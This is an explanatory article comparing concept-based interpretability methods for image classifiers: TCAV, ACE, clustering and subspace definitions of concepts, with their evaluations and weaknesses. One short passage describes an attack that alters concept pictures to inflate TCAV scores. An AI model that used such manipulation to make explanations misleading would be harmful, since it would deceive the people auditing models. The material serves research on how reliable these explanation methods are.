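# Finding concepts in neural activations: TCAV, ACE and clustering methods compared

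## What counts as a concept inside a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a score for each of its classes, such as "police van" or "golden retriever". Hidden layers between the pixels and the scores each compute new numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before. In concept-based explanation, a branch of AI research, researchers search the activations for structure that matches something a person could recognise, such as stripes, fur or a wheel, and then measure how much that structure contributes to the output.

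Researchers turned to concepts partly because they were dissatisfied with heatmaps, which colour in the pixels that most affected one decision. A heatmap can show that a dog's nose mattered, but not whether the nose's shape or colour mattered, and it covers only one photograph at a time. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people confidently drew contradictory conclusions from identical explanations of this kind.

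The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that the field has no single definition of a concept. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reserves the word for notions that natural language can describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Methods that search activations need a more concrete definition, so they treat a concept as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a subspace, that a researcher proposes as one unit of what the model represents.

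### One photograph, many points

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) examines how the image classifier GoogLeNet processes a photograph of a labrador retriever. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so it runs the same detectors at every position in the image. The activations of one layer therefore form a block of numbers, with position in the image along two sides and the detector, or channel, along the third. (Researchers also call a channel a unit or, loosely, a neuron.) Some channels in GoogLeNet respond to floppy ears, others to dog snouts or fur.

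The values of all the channels at one position, such as the spot over the labrador's ear, form a list of numbers called a feature vector. At that spot, the entries are high for the floppy-ear and fur channels and low for channels that respond to wheels. A layer with H rows, W columns and F channels yields H × W feature vectors of F numbers each. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) looked for concepts in photographs of police vans using layers with 14 × 14 positions, so each photograph supplied 196 feature vectors. In the last hidden layer of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, each feature vector has 2,048 entries.

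A list of F numbers is also a point in a space with F axes, one per channel. Fifty photographs with 196 positions each give 9,800 points, and concept discovery means finding structure in these points. The points don't include image coordinates, so an ear on the left of one photograph and an ear on the right of another can be close together. Researchers store the coordinates separately and use them afterwards to highlight where a concept is strong in a photograph. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, use tokens (pieces of text or small patches of an image) instead of positions.

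### Directions, subspaces and angles

If a layer has only three channels, we can picture each feature vector as a point in a room. One corner of the floor is the zero point, and the three edges that meet there are the axes. An arrow from the corner marks a direction, and points further along it have the same mix of channels in larger amounts. All the multiples of one arrow make up a straight line, a one-dimensional subspace. If two arrows don't lie on the same line, the sums of their multiples make up a flat sheet through the corner. This sheet is a two-dimensional subspace, and the two arrows are a basis for it.

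Two directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, as the edges of a room do. A ladder leaning against the wall is oblique to the floor. A space with n dimensions has room for at most n mutually orthogonal directions. It can hold more if some are oblique, but a measurement along one direction may then pick up part of another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five arrows in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart like the points of a pentagon, so that no two are orthogonal. If one unit of the first arrow is added to one unit of its neighbour, the total measured along the first arrow is 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the neighbour. A network can tolerate this interference as long as few of the five are active at once, which lets it store five things in two dimensions.

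Two standard techniques for finding structure in a set of points appear throughout the literature. The first, k-means clustering, sorts the points into k groups, where the researcher picks k. It starts from k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This finds compact clumps. Because k-means groups points only by distance, it may split points that belong on one line. For example, the activations for a faint wheel and a vivid wheel can share a direction and still lie far apart.

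Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions instead. Its first component is the direction along which the points vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A few components can often summarise points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Barez and colleagues trace this use of PCA back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied it to the hidden states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word. The algorithm makes the components perpendicular even when the concepts' directions are not. Suppose that wheel points spread along one line through zero, and equally many window points spread in the same way along another line 40 degrees away. PCA then gives one component midway between the two lines and another at right angles to it, and neither matches the wheel or the window direction.

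### Four definitions, from single neurons to subspaces

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) arranges earlier definitions of a concept and its own in four steps, D1 to D4, each of which removes a restriction.

Under D1 a concept is a single channel. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used this definition in *Network Dissection*. They collected images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each channel they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent, and compared those regions with the outlines. If the overlap exceeded 4 per cent of the combined area, they counted the channel as a detector for that concept. This threshold is low, but the paper also gives good evidence that channels match concepts better than random directions do. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes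 of the 256 channels in a late layer of the classifier AlexNet. A suitably adjusted network makes exactly the same predictions from the rotated activations, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching axis fell by 80 per cent.

So labelled concepts align with single channels far more often than with random directions. Still, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that concepts often align with a combination of channels. GoogLeNet has multiple floppy-ear channels that respond to ears of different droopiness and length, and D1 has to count each channel as a separate concept. It is just as common for D1 to treat unrelated patterns as one concept, because a single neuron can respond to a mixture of them, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) warn in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

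D2 allows a concept to be any direction, and so any mix of channels, as long as all the concepts are orthogonal to one another. PCA produces such concepts. A wheel whose appearance is spread over five channels can now be a single concept, but D2 handles related parts of one animal badly. The head and body of a golden retriever are both furry and golden, so the angle between their feature vectors is well under 90 degrees. Once "head" is assigned a direction, the direction for "body" can represent only what the body doesn't share with the head. Vielhaben and colleagues also use animal parts as their example, and argue that ordinary training doesn't force a network to make such concepts orthogonal.

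D3 no longer requires concept directions to be at right angles, so the directions for "head" and "body" can be close together. However, D3 still cannot represent a concept that varies in kind as well as in strength. If "wheel" is one direction, every wheel must have the same mix of channels, only weaker or stronger. But the wheels of a pickup and a trailer truck differ in tread, hubcap and size, so their activations may spread over a two-dimensional surface or a region with more dimensions.

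D4 therefore lets a concept be a subspace of any dimension at any angle. A concept C is the span of d basis vectors c₁, …, c_d, where d may differ between concepts. In a 2022 study, Vielhaben and colleagues compared PCA with their subspace method on ImageNet photographs of basketball. PCA needed separate directions for differently coloured shirts and never isolated the ball, while the subspace method put the shirts into one concept and found the ball as another. The gap was smaller for golden retrievers, which look much more alike, though PCA still split the nose in two. These results are only suggestive, because they were judged by eye on a few classes. The study also compared wheels across four vehicle classes (beach wagon, pickup, tow truck and trailer truck). The wheel subspaces lay close together, and a wheel concept from one class also picked out wheels in photographs of the others.

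Under D4, a subspace with enough dimensions can represent the whole dog, and an explanation that consists of the concept "dog" adds nothing to a heatmap. D4 is also still a linear definition, because its subspaces are flat. Vielhaben and colleagues defend flatness only for the last hidden layer, where a class score is just a weighted sum of the activations and the rest of the network cannot use curvature. They leave open the possibility of curved concepts in earlier layers, and *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) later defined concepts as curved surfaces.

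### Testing a concept and discovering one

None of the four definitions specifies where a concept comes from. In some methods, of which TCAV is the best known, a person names it. For example, a researcher gathers pictures of stripes, then checks whether the activations contain a matching direction and whether the classifier's "zebra" score depends on it. This suits someone with a specific suspicion, such as a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnostic model relies on an accepted sign of disease. But these methods can only test concepts that someone has thought of and has the resources to illustrate. Ghorbani and colleagues developed ACE, which groups image fragments without labels, in response to this limitation.

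Discovery can find concepts that few people would have thought to test. For the basketball class, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the players' jerseys mattered more to the classifier than the ball. They inspected 50 of the training images, and 48 contained a jersey. But a clustering algorithm returns unlabeled groups, so someone still has to look at a group and decide that it shows "jersey". That decision depends on human expectations, and some groups may have no good name.

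### Faithful explanations and understandable ones

Whether people recognise a concept is separate from whether the model uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and plausible if it convinces people. They illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words in the text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was right would not need it. They also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and call for assessing it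 by degree.

Designers of concept methods differ in how they weigh recognisability to people against faithfulness to the model. Ghorbani and colleagues ask that a concept be meaningful on its own, that its examples look alike, and that it be important for the prediction. Only the last of these concerns the model. Vielhaben and colleagues put faithfulness first. They add no term to their procedure to favour recognisable concepts, because such a term could make a model look more interpretable than it is, and they accept that non-experts may find the results obscure. That seems the right priority for auditing a model, where a tidy but wrong account does the most damage. However, faithfulness is hard to check because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on proxies, such as erasing the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the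 prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

### Two questions for comparing methods

Definitions D1 to D4 differ in whether a concept may have several dimensions and whether concepts may be oblique to one another. These two choices are independent, but this is hard to see from the four definitions because they omit one combination, in which concepts are subspaces of several dimensions that must all be orthogonal. Vielhaben and colleagues cover this case with a variant of their own method.

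| What one concept is | Several dimensions? | Oblique? |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel (D1) | No | No |
| A direction at right angles to all other concepts (D2) | No | No |
| A direction at any angle (D3) | No | Yes |
| A subspace at right angles to all other concepts | Yes | No |
| A subspace at any angle (D4) | Yes | Yes |

The 2022 basketball comparison does not separate the two questions, because PCA's concepts are one-dimensional and orthogonal, while the subspace method requires neither property. The shirts may have stayed together because their concept had several dimensions, because it did not have to be orthogonal to the others, or for both reasons.

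## How does TCAV test a concept that a person has named?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method used in the example of stripes and zebras. Users can test a concept without retraining the network, even if the concept isn't one of the network's classes.

### From example pictures to a direction

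The user first collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped fabrics and fences for "striped", and a second set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and small sets can be enough. Kim and colleagues tested the class "dumbbell" using 30 pictures per concept from an image search, and found that arms mattered more to that class than the other concepts they tried. Earlier researchers had noticed that images generated to activate a dumbbell neuron included an arm holding the weight.

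The network then processes both sets, and the user records the activations of one layer. In a convolutional network, TCAV joins the feature vectors from all positions into one list, so each picture becomes one point. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, which has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels, that point has 100,352 coordinates.

Next, a linear classifier learns to separate the concept points from the random points. Its boundary is a line if there are two activations, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane if there are more. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the normal to this boundary, the vector at right angles to it, pointing towards the concept's side. Kim and colleagues scale it to length one.

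A classifier that does badly on pictures it has not seen suggests the layer has no usable direction for the concept. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, classifiers could pick out colours in every layer but recognised objects and people better in later layers. Users can also check a CAV by sorting other pictures by how closely their activations line up with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, so the CAV had probably picked up business suits.

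### The directional derivative and the TCAV score

Having a direction for stripes doesn't yet show that the network uses it to recognise zebras. To find out, TCAV takes the gradient of the zebra logit, which is the class score before the network converts it into a probability. The gradient lists how fast the logit rises or falls as each activation increases. Multiplying it entry by entry with the CAV and adding up the results gives the directional derivative S, the rate at which the logit changes when the activations move a small step towards "striped":

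S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for picture x, h is the rest of the network up to the zebra logit, and v is the CAV.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the gradient for one zebra picture is (0.8, −0.2), and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 0.8 × 0.6 + (−0.2) × 0.8 = 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32. Because S is positive, making this picture's activations slightly more "striped" would raise its zebra logit.

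The gradient usually differs from picture to picture, so S does too. The TCAV score is the share of pictures of the class for which S is above zero. If 30 of 40 zebra pictures have a positive S, the score is 0.75. A score near 1 indicates that the concept almost always raises the logit, and a score near 0 indicates that it almost never does. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

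The score does not depend on the size of S. Thirty pictures with S = 0.001 and ten with S = −5 also give 0.75, although the concept lowers the zebra logit on average. Kim and colleagues chose the count because it is easy to interpret, and pointed out that other measures could include the magnitude. Ranking concepts by TCAV score therefore ranks them by how consistent their effects are, and ranking them by the size of their effects may give a different order.

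Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that the count also breaks down in the last hidden layer. A class logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so its gradient is the same for every picture. Every picture therefore has the same S, and the score for a single CAV can only be 0 or 1.

### The significance test and relative CAVs

A linear classifier will find some boundary even between two random sets of pictures, so a meaningless CAV also has a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to compare the gap between the average score and 0.5 with the variation between runs. Because they run two tests, they also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter.

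In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but it failed this test. "Striped" was the most important of the texture concepts in all the layers that passed. Because all the runs use the same concept pictures, the test cannot detect a poor choice of pictures. It also measures reliability rather than importance, so a small effect can pass. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across 500 runs, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors above 0.5. Testing dozens of concepts requires a stricter correction than one for two tests. Nicolson and colleagues require a p-value below 0.01 and compare the scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures, instead of assuming that chance gives exactly 0.5.

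Similar concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from orthogonal. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues use relative CAVs, where the user replaces the random pictures with examples of other concepts. For example, the classifier might separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. The resulting direction represents what distinguishes stripes from the other two and leaves out much of what they share. The relative score therefore depends on which concepts the user compares, and a class that responds to texture in general may show little sensitivity to any one of the three.

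### Tests against known answers, people and a doctor

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a setting where they knew roughly what the network relied on. They collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption on each, and trained four networks on versions with different amounts of caption noise. With no noise, every cab photograph had the caption "cab". With 30 per cent noise, each caption had a 30 per cent chance of being replaced with a random word.

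Each network could learn to rely on the object, the caption or both. Kim and colleagues tested which by measuring its accuracy on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than the caption, and the object's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the object as caption noise rose, and the object's TCAV score rose too. This is good evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses, but only for a few small networks and two concepts that are easy to tell apart.

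They also showed heatmaps from these networks to 50 people recruited online, using two of the noise levels and two heatmap methods. In each of six tasks, a participant saw four photographs with their heatmaps, rated the importance of the object and the caption on ten-point scales, and said how confident they were. Participants correctly identified the more important of the two only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Nobody in the study saw TCAV scores, so it shows a weakness of heatmaps but not whether TCAV helps its users.

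The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Its grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use at that level and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also fairly high for a category of aneurysms more typical of level 2. This matched a known fault in the network, which often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to make the model give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

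The level 1 result is more convincing because it agrees with the network's errors, not just with medical opinion. But it is a single case with one expert, and Kim and colleagues don't report trying to correct the network to see whether the errors went away.

### When the normal misses the concept

A linear classifier learns the direction that best separates the two sets of pictures, which may differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. Suppose stripes raise only channel 1, while bright lighting raises channels 1 and 2 equally. If brightness varies a lot between pictures, the classifier does best by subtracting channel 2 from channel 1, which cancels the brightness. Its normal is then about (0.71, −0.71), although stripes move the activations along (1, 0).

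If a class's logit depends only on channel 2, its gradient is (0, 1) for every picture, and stripes don't affect the logit. But the classifier's normal gives S = −0.71 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0, which wrongly suggests that stripes consistently count against the class.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call signals like brightness "distractors" and propose a pattern-based CAV that distractors affect much less. When each picture either shows the concept or doesn't, this CAV is the average activation of the concept pictures minus the average activation of the others. In the example above, brightness cancels out if it is equally common in both sets, which leaves a CAV of (1, 0) and the correct S = 0.

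Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of CAV by inserting timestamps into photographs of skin, brightening X-rays of hands, and generating pictures of artificial birds. They produced each picture with and without a concept and took the average change in activations as the true direction. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction in all 13 convolutional layers of the classifier VGG16. The test favours them by design, though, because a pattern-based CAV is a difference between average activations, which is bound to resemble the average change.

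The bird experiment is a fairer test. Pahde and colleagues defined each of ten bird classes by one body part, such as the wings or beak, and randomised the other parts, so a network had to use the defining part. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while CAVs from linear classifiers gave scores closer to 0.5. In the third network, ResNet18, all the methods reached the maximum distance.

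It is less clear how much the choice matters for ordinary networks. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, also compute CAVs from averages, mainly to save time. Their method was on average 46 times faster than training a standard linear classifier, and they found that it led to equivalent insights when used for TCAV. They also prove that the two methods agree if, among other conditions, the activations in each set vary equally in all directions, which means that no distractor stands out. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that ridge regression, a common linear classifier, approaches the difference of averages when its penalty on large weights is strong enough.

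Averages take little compute, so researchers can reasonably calculate both CAVs and treat a disagreement as a warning. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifiers for detecting whether a picture contains a concept, because the goal there is good separation. The direction for detecting a concept differs from the direction for adding it wherever concept directions are not at right angles to each other.

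### Layers, entangled concepts and position

Even a CAV that fits its example pictures well may represent something other than its label, or produce different results in different layers. Nicolson and colleagues studied both problems using Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which they controlled every object's colour, shape and texture. They also studied them using ResNet50 on ordinary photographs.

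They prove that steps along CAVs in an earlier and a later layer have the same effect only under conditions that real networks are unlikely to meet. TCAV scores from different layers can therefore conflict. They measure this with an agreement score that is 1 if a concept's effect has the same sign in every layer and 0 if the layers are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet50. Even splits were rare, but 23 per cent of the Elements scores and 14 per cent of the ResNet50 scores were 0.5 or lower. Someone who tests only one layer therefore has a real chance of reaching a conclusion that another layer would contradict.

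A CAV can also mix its concept with others, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. In one version of Elements, the only red shapes were triangles. The researchers tested the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't include colour, and found a high TCAV score for red. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so they argue that it probably didn't use red and that the score came from the overlap between the CAVs for red and triangle. Their argument isn't conclusive, because every red shape in this data was a triangle, so a network could use red as an extra clue without making mistakes. The score for red doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

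*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) addresses this problem by making the CAVs of correlated concepts orthogonal after training. But there may be little left to separate if two concepts always appeared together in the network's training data. When Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

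Because TCAV joins the activations at all positions into one list, a CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. CAVs trained on pictures with stripes on the left had most of their weight on the left of the image. Nicolson and colleagues used this on a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left". Stripes on the left scored high for this class, while stripes on the right often scored no better than chance, as expected.

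These problems matter most when the right answer is unknown. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested it with medical signs that experts had labelled. With random pictures as the comparison set, the classifiers used to produce the CAVs were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, and chance is 50 per cent. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when experts had labelled the comparison pictures as lacking the sign.

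The TCAV scores looked sensible in both cases, because irregular or atypical signs pointed towards cancer. But with the second comparison set, the CAV for regular blood vessel structures was more similar to the CAV for irregular ones than to any other, although the two signs have opposite meanings. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. The explanations were plausible, but there was no good evidence that they were faithful to the model. Agreement with medical knowledge is therefore weak evidence on its own, and it was also the main support for the level 4 retinopathy result.

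An attacker can also manipulate TCAV scores by altering the concept pictures. *GCAV* (2025) describes an attack in which slightly altered pictures of dots raised the score for "dotted" in one GoogLeNet layer from 0.52 to 0.96. Averaged over the layers, TCAV scores rose by 62 per cent. *GCAV* proposes a single CAV that combines information from several layers. This limited the rise to 43 per cent, which is still far from robust.

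Nicolson and colleagues think people can still use CAVs, but they recommend testing several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected CAVs, and plotting where in the image each CAV has its weight.

### Scores that change from run to run

Two recent studies disagree about how to make TCAV scores stable. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) trained CAVs with between 10 and 300 random examples, for networks that process images, text, tables, or images and text together. They found that the variance of a CAV is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples.

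In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling, probably because S is close to zero for some pictures. A tiny change in the CAV can then flip the sign of S and change the count. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may see a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They recommend dividing the random examples among several modest-sized runs and averaging the scores.

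In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue against dividing the examples, because this makes each CAV noisier and moves the average score towards 0.5. They train one CAV on all the examples and let each picture contribute Φ(S/τ) to the score instead of 0 or 1. Here τ is the standard deviation of S due to sampling, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If τ is 0.16, a picture with S = 0.32 contributes 0.98 and one with S = 0.016 contributes 0.54, whereas the original count would give both 1. If the sampling errors follow a normal distribution, each contribution can be read as the probability that the picture's true S is positive.

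According to both studies, a single run with the original count is unreliable near zero. For users who can estimate τ, the gradual count seems the better remedy, because another version of it has the same expected score as averaging over several runs and no more variance. It does not solve the problem of magnitude, though, because a tiny effect still counts almost fully if τ is even smaller. Users who care about the size of an effect should therefore report S itself.

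### One direction per concept, at any angle

TCAV represents each concept by a single direction. The user trains each CAV separately, so these directions may be oblique to each other. This makes TCAV a D3 method in the classification from D1 to D4.

TCAV therefore shares D3's weakness with concepts that vary in kind, such as wheels. Suppose that car wheels move the activations along (1, 0) and truck wheels along (0, 1). If the concept pictures contain equal numbers of both, the CAV for "wheel" will point midway between them, at about (0.71, 0.71). If a class's logit rises with truck wheels and falls equally with car wheels, its gradient is (−1, 1) and S is zero. TCAV then detects no sensitivity to wheels, even though the class depends on them heavily. A user who suspected this could test the two kinds separately. Concept activation regions, a later extension, do not rely on a single direction.

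The user also has to choose every concept that TCAV tests, so someone testing the "basketball" class could easily overlook jerseys. ACE finds candidate concepts itself and ranks them by TCAV score.

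## How does ACE discover concepts without labels?

Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) needs a trained classifier and some photographs of one class, but no example pictures of any concept. It cuts the photographs into pieces, groups the pieces that produce similar activations, and runs TCAV on each group as if a person had collected it. *Automating interpretability* (Ghorbani, Wexler and Kim, 2019) first presented the method as DTCAV, and a revised version renamed it ACE.

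### Cutting the photographs into segments

To explain a class such as "zebra", Ghorbani and colleagues take 50 training photographs of it. The SLIC algorithm divides each photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour. SLIC is a form of k-means that groups the pixels of a single image by position and colour.

A concept could be as small as a patch of fur or as large as a whole animal, so SLIC runs three times on each photograph, with settings of 15, 50 and 80 segments. This gives up to 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 for the class. The small segments mostly contain colours and textures, and the large ones contain parts of objects or whole objects. Some segments are almost the same at two resolutions. ACE finds these duplicates by dividing the area two segments share by the area they cover together, and removes them.

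### Grouping the segments

The experiments used Inception-V3, a classifier that takes square images of a fixed size. ACE enlarges each segment to that size and fills the space around its irregular outline with a uniform grey, which preprocessing converts to zero. The segment's original position and size in the photograph then no longer matter. In one case, ACE grouped two car windows together although one was twice as big as the other.

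ACE passes each enlarged segment through the network as a full image and records the activations of a late layer, mixed_8. Ghorbani and colleagues found that this layer best balanced matching textures and colours with matching objects. The activations make each segment a point in activation space, where similar-looking segments should be close together.

K-means then sorts the points into 25 groups. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried algorithms that set the number of groups automatically, but k-means gave the best results. One of the others, Affinity Propagation, typically returned between 30 and 70 groups, which they had to merge in a second round of clustering.

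K-means has to put every segment somewhere, even a human face that appears in a single zebra photograph. ACE therefore keeps a group only if it meets one of three conditions:

| Share of the photographs that contain the group | Segments required | Example from the "basketball" class |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 per cent | No minimum | The ball, which usually appears once per photograph |
| 25 to 50 per cent | More than 40 | Hands |
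| More than 10 per cent | More than 80 | A crowd, which fills many segments in a few photographs |

ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each remaining group. TCAV then scores the groups on new photographs of the class. ACE drops the groups that fail TCAV's significance test and ranks the rest by their scores.

### How a group becomes a direction

TCAV requires a direction, but k-means produces groups of points. The code that Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) released as *ACE* uses the ordinary TCAV software to compute CAVs for each group, training a linear classifier to separate the group's segments from random photographs. The instructions recommend repeating this with more than 20 sets of random photographs. The cluster centre only determines which 40 segments stay in the group. Schwalbe's 2022 review is therefore mistaken in stating that ACE uses the centre as the concept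 vector, as both the paper and its code show. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a tool for exploring concepts, follows ACE's procedure, training 20 CAVs for each ACE group and averaging the TCAV scores.

Using the cluster centre instead of the CAV can reverse a result. Suppose a layer has two channels and every image activates channel 1 strongly. The random photographs average (5, 0) and the segments in a group average (5, 1), so only channel 2 distinguishes the group. Scaled to length one, the cluster centre is about (0.98, 0.20), which points almost entirely along channel 1. If the activations in both sets vary equally in all directions, the CAV, which is the classifier's normal, is close to (0, 1). If the gradient of a class's logit is (1, −1) for every image, the centre gives S ≈ 0.78 and a TCAV score of 1, while the CAV gives S ≈ −1 and a score of 0.

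Later comparisons do not always test ACE itself. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) used k-means on the feature vectors of whole photographs in place of ACE, assuming it would find similar directions. Their results therefore apply directly to k-means but only loosely to ACE.

ACE shows people a concept as a group of segments, which occupies a region of activation space and may vary in several ways, but it scores the concept using a single direction. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore classify ACE as one-dimensional in their 2023 comparison. They also list its concepts as arbitrarily oriented, like CAVs in TCAV.

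Even that single direction is not very stable. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained CAVs for the same concept with different random pictures and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Inception-V3, the average similarity was only 0.34, or an angle of about 70 degrees. For CAVs computed from averages, it was 0.80, or about 37 degrees. Part of the difference came from randomness in training the classifiers. The study also used hand-labelled concept pictures rather than ACE segments.

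ACE's rankings may be less fragile than its individual CAVs. When Schmalwasser and colleagues ran ACE with both kinds of CAV, the most important concepts looked similar. For the lionfish, a striped fish, the top concept was stripes both times, scoring 0.73 with classifiers and 0.78 with averages. However, they compared the concepts by eye, for only a few classes.

### What ACE found in ImageNet

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Many of the results were reassuring. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle had a high score and the asphalt under it did not. Other results suggested that the network relied on the background. For the European gallinule, a water bird, a concept showing grass scored 0.73 and one showing parts of the bird scored 0.46, so grass raised the class score more consistently than those parts did. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested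 adding training photographs with more varied backgrounds.

ACE can also expose faults in the data. Huang and colleagues used it to extract 1,211 concepts from 143 classes of GoogLeNet. Most concepts for "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, counted against the class, and many were incomprehensible patches. The concept that counted most strongly against it showed tiger stripes. The network had classified 11 photographs labeled "tiger cat" as tigers. The photographs did show tigers, so the labels were wrong.

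Some concepts looked like duplicates. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents them separately. K-means could also produce this result by splitting one varied concept into several clusters, and ACE has no step for merging them. Some other groups made little sense to people, but none of these was among the five highest-scoring concepts for any of the 100 classes.

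### Do people recognise the groups?

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the groups were coherent by asking 30 people to pick the odd image out. Each question showed five images from one concept and one from elsewhere. Fifteen questions used ACE concepts and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand for the *Network Dissection* experiments. Participants answered 99 per cent of the ACE questions correctly, compared with 97 per cent of the hand-labelled ones.

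This is good evidence that the segments in a group look alike, but it doesn't show that ACE's concepts are better than hand-labelled ones. Both averages were close to the maximum, at 14.9 and 14.6 out of 15. ACE had also kept only the 40 most typical segments of each group, which would make an intruder easier to spot.

A group can be coherent without meaning anything to people, so Ghorbani and colleagues ran another test with 30 participants. In each question, participants saw four segments from one ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, along with the photographs they came from, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the ACE concept about 96 per cent of the time.

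They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word for that concept or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77 per cent of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People could mostly tell what such a group showed, but they disagreed about how broad the concept was. This matters when the name is used in an explanation, because "the network relies on faces" and "the network relies on people" are different claims.

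### Deleting and inserting concepts

The tests with people cannot show whether the network uses the concepts, so Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two tests that earlier researchers had used for individual pixels. In the concept deletion test, they remove concepts from a photograph one at a time, starting with the most important, and measure how quickly the classifier's accuracy falls. They also call this test "smallest destroying concepts" because the aim is to find the smallest set of concepts whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

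The concept insertion test, also called "smallest sufficient concepts", works in the opposite direction. Researchers start with an empty image, add concepts in order of importance, and measure how quickly accuracy recovers. If an explanation correctly identifies what the network relies on, the first few concepts should account for most of the change in accuracy in both tests.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 photographs not used to discover the concepts. They cut up each photograph as before and assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar examples. Adding just the five most important concepts restored about 80 per cent of the original accuracy, and removing them made more than 80 per cent of the correct predictions wrong. Adding or removing concepts in random order, or from the least important upwards, had a weaker effect.

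The comparison with random order makes this test decent evidence that the ranking by TCAV score is informative, but weaker evidence that ACE has found the right concepts. The CAVs affect only the order of removal, and everything else depends on the segments, so the test doesn't show that the network represents each concept as a direction. The number of concepts removed is also a poor measure of how much of the photograph is gone. Five large segments may cover an entire zebra, in which case we should expect the classifier to fail once they are removed.

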